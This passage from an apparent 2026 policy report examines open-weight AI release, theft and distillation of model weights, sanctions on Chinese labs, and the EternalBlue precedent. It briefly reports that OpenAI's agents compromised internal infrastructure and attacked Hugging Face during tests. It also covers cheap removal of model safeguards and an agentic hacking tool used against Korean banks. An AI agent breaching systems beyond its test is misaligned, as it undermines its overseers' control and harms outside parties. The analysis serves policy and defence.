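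The best evidence for the signatories' argument about defence is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July. Closed models had refused to help the company investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said GLM-5.2 helped it contain the attack "very quickly". A company under attack cannot wait for a provider to approve its account, and it may not want to send a provider logs full of passwords. But GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models, so the episode supports keeping models of that strength available more than it supports publishing every stronger model. Closed developers could also meet part of defenders' need by vetting them before an emergency.

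Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, considers this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because large technology companies gain a lot from a shared tool, while organisations that seldom update their computers gain much less.

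Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter within days. He rejects a ban but doubts the claim that open models make safeguards easier to develop, writing that "the opposite" seemed at least as likely. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* lists his preferred remedies as controls on chips, mandatory safety testing and action against distillation. The editorial objects that these favour companies that already own large amounts of computing power. It also notes that companies on the other side benefit from open models, since Nvidia sells more chips if many small companies build AI, and Meta's open models undercut its rivals.

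American officials were meanwhile considering limits on Chinese models. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report published in June, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and calls them a growing threat to American security. In July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department to oppose an outright ban. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies for stealing American intellectual property. Such sanctions would depend on how a company trained its model rather than what the model can do, so a developer could avoid them by training without American models' outputs and still release an equally dangerous model.

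Z.ai has shown some willingness to delay releasing weights. In August it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the announcement, which traeai reproduces in part, Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks". Two weeks is very short, since even at its April pace Mozilla would have fixed only about 200 bugs in one browser in that time. But Z.ai accepted the principle that some models need a delay, so the length of the delay is left to negotiate.

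The Chinese government promotes open-source AI in its national plans. Open models bring Chinese companies foreign users and give other countries an alternative to American suppliers. The government also has reasons for caution, and its official guidance in 2025 listed help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among AI's risks. Companies must already register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public, but the checks focus on political content and were not designed to cover publishing weights abroad.

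### Choices before release

A capability threshold determines which models need special treatment. It should depend on how much a model adds to what attackers can already download, and it should apply to the model as an attacker might alter it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as harmful as it could make it in biology and hacking. It released the original models after concluding that even the altered version stayed below its own danger threshold.

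Developers have an interest in passing their own tests, so governments want outsiders to repeat them. At present, these outside tests often come too late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, about three weeks after Z.ai was due to release the weights, and AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way only once anyone could download it. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly covers only closed models. Early access for a government institute would be a modest request of a company that already gives it to security partners. A Chinese company might refuse to give an American institute access, but a Chinese institute could run agreed tests instead and share the results.

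After testing, a developer can release a model in stages, offering hosted access first to vetted defenders, then to the public, and publishing the weights last. If it finds a serious problem, it can stop the release at any point before it publishes the weights, but not afterward. Staged release suits hacking risks because defenders can fix the vulnerabilities the model finds before the weights are public.

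Removing dangerous material from the training data works better for biology than for hacking. In 2025 researchers at AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' other abilities did not noticeably suffer, and restoring the missing knowledge took far more additional training than undoing ordinary refusals. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, so filtering would do little against a group that already had the right documents. Filtering is also a poor way to prevent hacking, because breaking software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

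Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's weights hard to alter for harmful purposes. Researchers published promising methods in 2024, but others soon found that modest changes to an attack could defeat them. A developer could add such training as an extra obstacle, but should not publish a model that would be dangerous if that obstacle failed.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to take these precautions. As with careless custody, fining developers for releasing a model without the required tests would work better than making them pay damages after an attack. The EU's AI Act comes close to this, since it exempts open models from some duties but still requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer might respond by excluding Europe from its licence, as Meta did when it withheld rights to Llama 4 from companies and individuals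 based in the EU, but criminals in Europe would ignore the licence.

Trade penalties are meant to deter developers that domestic law cannot reach, by threatening either the company or its government. They are harder to use against Z.ai because the United States had already imposed one of its standard penalties before the company published GLM-5.3. It put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, alleging that the company had helped China's military modernise.

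The supplier's calculation shows why that matters. Take invented values of p = 1, r = 0.4, C = 40, K = 2 and B = 10. If the company thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of further sanctions whatever it publishes, the left side is:

(1 × 0.4 − 0.3) × 40 + 2 = 6

The company therefore publishes the model. If Washington could convince it that restraint would cut that chance to 10 per cent, the left side would rise to 14 and the company would hold the model back. A believable promise to spare or delist companies that follow the rule could achieve more than a harsher penalty. Penalties on China as a whole would be even less believable, because both governments quickly retreated from their tariffs in 2025. They would also anger countries that use Chinese models and have just seen Washington cut off Fable 5.

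### When one developer refuses

A rule against open release can't keep a capability from non-state groups if a developer outside the rule openly releases a model that has it. The table assumes that most leading developers take part and one declines.

| Measure | What it can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Warns defenders what the refuser's next model may be able to do |
| Outside testing | Keeps participants from publishing a dangerous model by mistake; examines the refuser's model after release |
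| Staged release | Gives defenders time until the refuser catches up |
| Removing dangerous data | Very little once the refuser publishes a capable model with that knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant training | Very little, since attackers can choose the refuser's model |
| Liability | Makes participants careful, but may send their customers to the refuser |
| Trade penalties | Could change the refuser's mind, if it believes both the threat and the promise to lift it |

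If one open developer refuses to withhold its weights, how much the others' restraint still improves safety depends mainly on how far behind them it is. If it trails by a year, their restraint could give defenders most of that year to prepare. If it leads, they lose customers for almost no gain in safety.

Participants will probably insist on a way to end the restrictions, and the draft norm suggests lifting them from a model once anyone can download an equally capable one. This makes joining less risky, because the most a company can lose is the head start of a company that refuses to join. But a single release could free everyone else to publish at the same level, so officials would need to check the refusing company's claims about its model before lifting the restrictions. The threshold for the next, stronger generation would stay in place.

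Defenders should plan around the date when the developer that refused to delay is likely to catch up, whatever the participants have promised. They can use the delay to prepare only if they have access to the closed model. A government that asks open developers to delay should therefore get defenders access to that model as soon as it crosses the threshold. These defenders should include hospitals and power companies in countries without a leading AI developer.

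## Dealing with stolen and copied models

A developer whose model weights are stolen is a victim, unlike one that chose to publish them. Threatening the victim can at most make it more careful, so the threat has to reach the thief or whoever passes the model on later. The developer becomes a target only if it was careless, in which case a negligence doctrine would apply.

A rival can steal a closed model's weights, which gives it the model itself, or distill the model, which produces a weaker copy but doesn't require a break-in. Chinese companies have reportedly used distillation on a very large scale, while weight theft seems to be rare.

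### Known cases of weight theft

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of scientists writes for governments, found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. Alper still describes known cases as few in an autumn 2026 Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

The closest well-documented cases are leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French developer, posted a copy of one of Mistral's older models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak, said the copy carried a watermark, and asked only for credit. Neither model was very dangerous, and neither leaker seems to have been publicly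 punished.

The list of known thefts may be short because companies guard their weights well, or because they fail to notice thefts. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft is easy to miss. A company that does notice one has a reason to keep quiet, since the news could worry investors, and it often has no legal duty to tell the public.

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their model weights, and for details of how they guard them. He said theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, while theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.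 A member of the minority party can't compel companies to answer such letters, so a company with an embarrassing theft to report could decline.

### How secure the weights are

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights. Each level should stop an attacker of roughly the size shown in the table.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
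|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur | Days | $1,000 | A curious hacker |
| 2 | One professional | Weeks | $10,000 | An opportunistic criminal |
| 3 | Ten professionals | Months | $1 million | A crime syndicate or a company insider |
| 4 | A hundred | A year | $10 million | A capable state's routine operation |
| 5 | A thousand | Years | $1 billion | A leading state's top priority |

RAND thought that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

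Developers have improved their security since then. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest models, including a rule that two people must approve certain kinds of access. The controls were meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, but not the most capable states or insiders with special access. That is roughly RAND's third level without that level's protection against insiders. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to decide how well to guard models with particular abilities. These are the companies' own targets and descriptions, and outsiders have published little to confirm them.

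One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. At a megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it out, which gives security staff time to notice.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies never reached the unreleased Claude model he wanted. But OpenAI's own agents compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. RAND's levels are also based on human attackers. If AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, one person with a stolen access key might be able to commit a crime that once took a syndicate, and a company that kept the same defences would drop to a lower level.

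For now, states are probably the most likely to steal a leading model's weights. This helps deterrence, because a state has more to lose than a gang. But a state that steals a model also has to keep it secure, and even the best intelligence agencies sometimes lose control of their tools.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, developed an exploit, later known as EternalBlue, for a flaw in Windows. It reportedly used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The agency then reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

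On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's National Health Service trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. A British researcher slowed it within hours by registering a web address he found in its code.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it soon spread to multinational companies. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no practical way to recover their files. It also stole passwords, which let it infect computers that already had Microsoft's fix. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

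| Stage | Who was responsible | Public consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and losing the exploit | The NSA, though it has never officially said so | No known penalty for the agency |
| Publishing it | The Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still unknown | None |
| WannaCry | North Korea, according to the US and British governments | US charges against three men and sanctions on one of them; no arrests |
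| NotPetya | Russian military intelligence, according to the same governments | Sanctions, and US charges against six officers; no trials |

Two people who had taken NSA material home went to prison, but American prosecutors never publicly accused either of supplying the Shadow Brokers. So the governments named the last users of the exploit and imposed some penalties on them, while the people who published it escaped punishment. North Korea and Russia were already under heavy sanctions, and both kept hacking.

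Catching the Shadow Brokers early might not have kept the NSA's hacking tools from spreading. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some of the tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have captured them when the NSA used them in an attack, which would mean that a spy agency can lose a tool just by using it.

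A stolen AI model would spread in much the same way, because copies are free and later recipients need no connection to the first thief. It would be harder to contain than EternalBlue in one respect. Microsoft's fix protected every computer that installed it from that exploit, but no fix would disable a stolen model, which could go on finding other flaws. It would be easier to contain in another respect, because EternalBlue was a small file that ran on almost anything, whereas a leading model needs a server with expensive processors. A gang with the weights would have to rent, buy or steal the computing power, and each of those might draw attention.

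### Why punishing the first thief is not enough

An onward leak is the passage of a capability from a first thief or recipient to others. Suppose that a developer and three governments each hold a copy of a dangerous model, and that each has a 5 per cent chance per year of letting it reach a non-state group. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ = 18.5%

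Now suppose that a threat deters one of the governments from ever leaking the model. The chance that at least one of the other three holders leaks it is still 14.3 per cent. If all four instead halved their own risk, the total would fall to 9.6 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the comparison suggests that modest improvements by every holder can reduce the risk more than perfect behaviour by one. The danger also grows if any holder passes the model to another government.

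Punishing the theft itself may even remove a reason not to pass the model on. If a government expects the same sanctions for stealing a model whether or not it passes the model on, its f (the chance of punishment without a transfer) is as large as its p × r. The threat of punishment then no longer deters a transfer, and only K, the government's own loss from a transfer, does. A state that wants to prevent onward leaks should therefore impose a moderate penalty for the theft and reserve a much heavier one for passing the model on.

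It would still have to show which holder had done so, which is hard when the copies are identical. The victim could reduce this problem by privately telling a known thief that it will hold the thief responsible for any harm done with the stolen copy, even if someone else steals that copy. This is a negligence doctrine, but a fairer one than the one Levi objected to, because a state that took a dangerous model on purpose has less excuse for guarding it badly than a state whose own laboratory was robbed. However, the victim may have to reveal how it knows about the theft, and a thief that still has its copy may then hide it better.

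### The American response to distillation

There is far more public evidence about distillation than about weight theft. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes disclosures by three American developers in February 2026. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. One network that resold access ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the copying among ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours.

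The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, signed. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the government committed to share information with developers, help them work out defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign copiers accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

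*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank IAPS, welcomed the memorandum but noted that it named no penalty and no plan for enforcing one. The memorandum also didn't address chips. A company that has copied millions of answers still needs advanced chips to train a model on them, so IAPS wants officials to consider distillation when deciding who may buy chips or rent them remotely.

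Congress was working on a bill at the same time, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. Its main steps are:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, officials assess which foreign companies have copied closed American models without permission, and who sold them fraudulent accounts.
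2. A government committee votes on whether to put those companies on the Entity List.
3. The president may also freeze their assets, but does not have to.

The bill forbids what it calls a "model extraction attack". The term covers getting around access restrictions or using false credentials, but also merely breaking a developer's rule against training on its model's answers. Officials may infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its queries, which is sensible because few companies would disclose that purpose themselves. Officials would need to take some care with a start-up that had only broken a contract.

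The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that it would cost about $35 million through 2031. In June Huizenga drafted an amendment to add the text to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). Just Security had thought it might be added to the annual defence bill. The House passed a defence bill on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debating that year's bill had failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 15 November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, by the student writer Hansen (2026), still urged Congress to pass the distillation bill.

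Even if the bill became law, it would work slowly. Its assessment of which companies had copied a model would take 180 days, and open models might match that model independently by about the time the assessment finished.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published the most detailed accusation so far. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It listed the models that several of the companies had copied, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

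In *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, Shepard (2026) quotes Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang, who called the accusation a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". None of the six companies immediately answered Shepard's questions.

The advisory's central charge is well supported, because several developers had separately described the same conduct. But some details are hard to accept as written. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until late September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied, although OpenAI published its weights for anyone to use. Chinese officials could cite these two entries to dismiss the whole document.

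How much the copying helped is also uncertain. Just Security's article on the April measures said the public record did not show how important distillation was to any particular laboratory. The agencies later called distillation central, and they may have secret evidence for that. The advisory also gives only limited support for punishing the Chinese state, because knowing about a company's conduct is different from directing it.

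### Penalties and their effect

The United States does not seem to have punished any of the six companies for distillation. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation, Beijing warned that it would respond to any penalty with its own, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland).

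On 23 November the Commerce Department did list a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba, but Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote it as acting on the risk that chips would reach unauthorised users. Alibaba denied ever diverting chips. The previous additions to the list were in October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, so nobody joined it for distillation in the months after the memorandum. (Z.ai had been on it since January 2025 for other reasons.)

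The copying continued after the warnings. The clearest evidence concerns Moonshot, which the State Department had named in April. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported in July that a White House official had accused Moonshot of secretly copying Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and the September advisory repeated the charge. Anthropic released Fable 5 nearly seven weeks after the memorandum, and the June suspension took it offline for almost three weeks. If the accusation is right, Moonshot copied Fable 5 after the memorandum, in the few weeks the model was available before Kimi K3 came out in July. By mid-2026, Z.ai had also copied billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026).

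The companies might have copied even more without the warnings, and nobody has published figures that would allow a before-and-after comparison. Still, the copying roughly fits the supplier's calculation. American investigators identified the companies quickly, so p was high. The gain, B, was large because copied answers can save a developer much of the cost of original research. But the decision to hold back the listings in June showed that r was close to zero, so the threat, p times r, was almost zero too.

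Just Security proposes raising the pressure in stages. The government would start with the Entity List, then cut off rented computing power and punish individual executives, and finally freeze the laboratories' assets. At each stage, it would state what a company must do to avoid the next. Stages make the threat more believable because the first is fairly easy to carry out. But Just Security notes that listed Chinese firms have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that China could restrict the minerals American industry needs. It also accepts that American developers trained their own models on data scraped from the internet, which invites a charge of hypocrisy and may make allies reluctant to help.

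### From a copied model to a criminal

Distillation would be mainly a commercial dispute if the copies stayed inside Chinese companies. Just Security argues that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and that a company releasing it openly could put it in the hands of hackers or people seeking biological weapons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, puts the cost of removing an open model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

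To show that this has happened, someone would have to establish four things:

1. The copied answers gave the model a dangerous ability that it would otherwise have lacked.
2. The developer released that model openly.
3. A non-state group used it to do harm.
4. The group could not have done as well with another model.

The committees cite a series of attacks on South Korean banks as an early warning. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into at least five lenders. The largest reported theft was from Shinhan Bank, where the attacker took about 25,000 customers' names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese open-source tool that looks for weaknesses in computer systems and plans attacks on them.

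ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6. The security company CrowdStrike, which recovered the attacker's files, thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Like the young man in Addis Ababa, this attacker had asked an AI tool for help with a CV. The CV described a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, but the birth date first entered would have made the applicant 19. Nobody has confirmed that the person exists.

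The third condition is therefore met, because an apparently non-state attacker used Chinese open-weight models to do real harm. The rest is much less certain. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller, so the attack may not have depended on anyone downloading the weights. The agencies' advisory ties DeepSeek's copying to its R1 and V3 models, which are older than V4.1-Flash. IAPS considers it likely, but not proven, that the first V4 model also relied on distillation.

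The fourth condition looks weakest. The attacker was already using Grok 4.6, and ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). Someone with resold access to several models could probably have attacked the banks without DeepSeek. The article also quotes Lim Jong-in, a Korean security professor, warning against blaming China just because the tool is Chinese.

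GLM-5.3 may be stronger evidence that distillation spreads dangerous capabilities. It nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for Chrome, and its safeguards are easy to remove. Z.ai had copied reasoning from two advanced American models before publishing it. Better reasoning probably helps with hacking, but nobody has shown how good GLM-5.3 would have been without the copied material, and Z.ai has capable engineers of its own. Distillation probably brings dangerous open models forward by some months, which is a good reason to resist it, but stopping it would not prevent them.

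Copied abilities can also pass from one company to the next. According to an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security, other Chinese laboratories pick up these abilities from the first copiers' published methods and open models. Nobody after the first company needs to break any rule, so sanctions on that company would not reach the others.

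### Making theft and copying less useful

Denial has a large advantage against thieves and copiers because it works even on those no government can identify or will punish. It also does not require Washington to risk a trade war. But each form of denial has drawbacks, and none would stop every thief.

The agencies advise developers to detect distillation by looking for accounts that run day and night or use their full allowance as soon as they open. A developer can then quietly send a suspect's questions to a weaker model, or vary the answers to make them less useful for training. This lowers B even if the developer doesn't know who is behind the account.

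Most accounts flagged as copiers may be innocent. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, a test that catches 95 per cent of copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 95 copiers and 999 honest customers among 100,000 accounts. More than nine in ten of the flagged accounts would be honest. Asking an honest customer to prove its identity would be a nuisance, but secretly giving it worse answers could be dangerous if it were a hospital or a company under attack. Developers should keep that measure for cases with much stronger evidence.

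AI companies could find better evidence of copying by sharing information, since people who copy models spread their accounts across several companies. Just Security reports that the companies share little because they fear breaking competition law, and it recommends that the government clarify what they may exchange. In October two members of Congress proposed a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the standards and allows another year to publish them, so clarifying competition law would probably help sooner.

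The most ambitious idea for preventing weight theft is to tie weights to particular hardware. The developer encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them, and a thief who copies the file cannot use it. If this worked reliably, it would also stop onward leaks, because nobody who later received the file could use it either. Chips with suitable features already exist, but in 2025 academic researchers defeated several manufacturers' protections using cheap equipment and physical access to the machines. A state that could seize a data centre or bribe its way in might do the same. Encryption also would not stop a customer from distilling the model through its ordinary service, or prevent the spread of weights that a developer has published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that after publication, export controls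 can work only at the right chokepoints.

Reporting a theft promptly can make what was stolen less useful. Microsoft had a fix ready a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, apparently because the NSA had warned it. Without that fix, WannaCry would have done far more damage. But a warning helps only those who can act on it, and the health service trusts that WannaCry disrupted had not protected their computers in time.

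A developer whose model is stolen should therefore report both the theft and what the model can do. Software makers could then use the same model to look for the flaws a thief would find, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could check orders more carefully. Developers would be more likely to report quickly if governments spared them some of the consequences, as the draft norm does for states.

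The most likely targets can prepare before any theft. The attacker in South Korea avoided the banks' core systems and got in through weaker ones, including a service that let brokers check on loan applications. Banks can find many such weaknesses with the AI tools that attackers use. After the attacks, South Korean officials were considering easing the rules on separating banks' networks so that banks could strengthen their AI defences. Regulators elsewhere could check now whether their rules prevent hospitals, banks and power companies from using the models that criminals already have.
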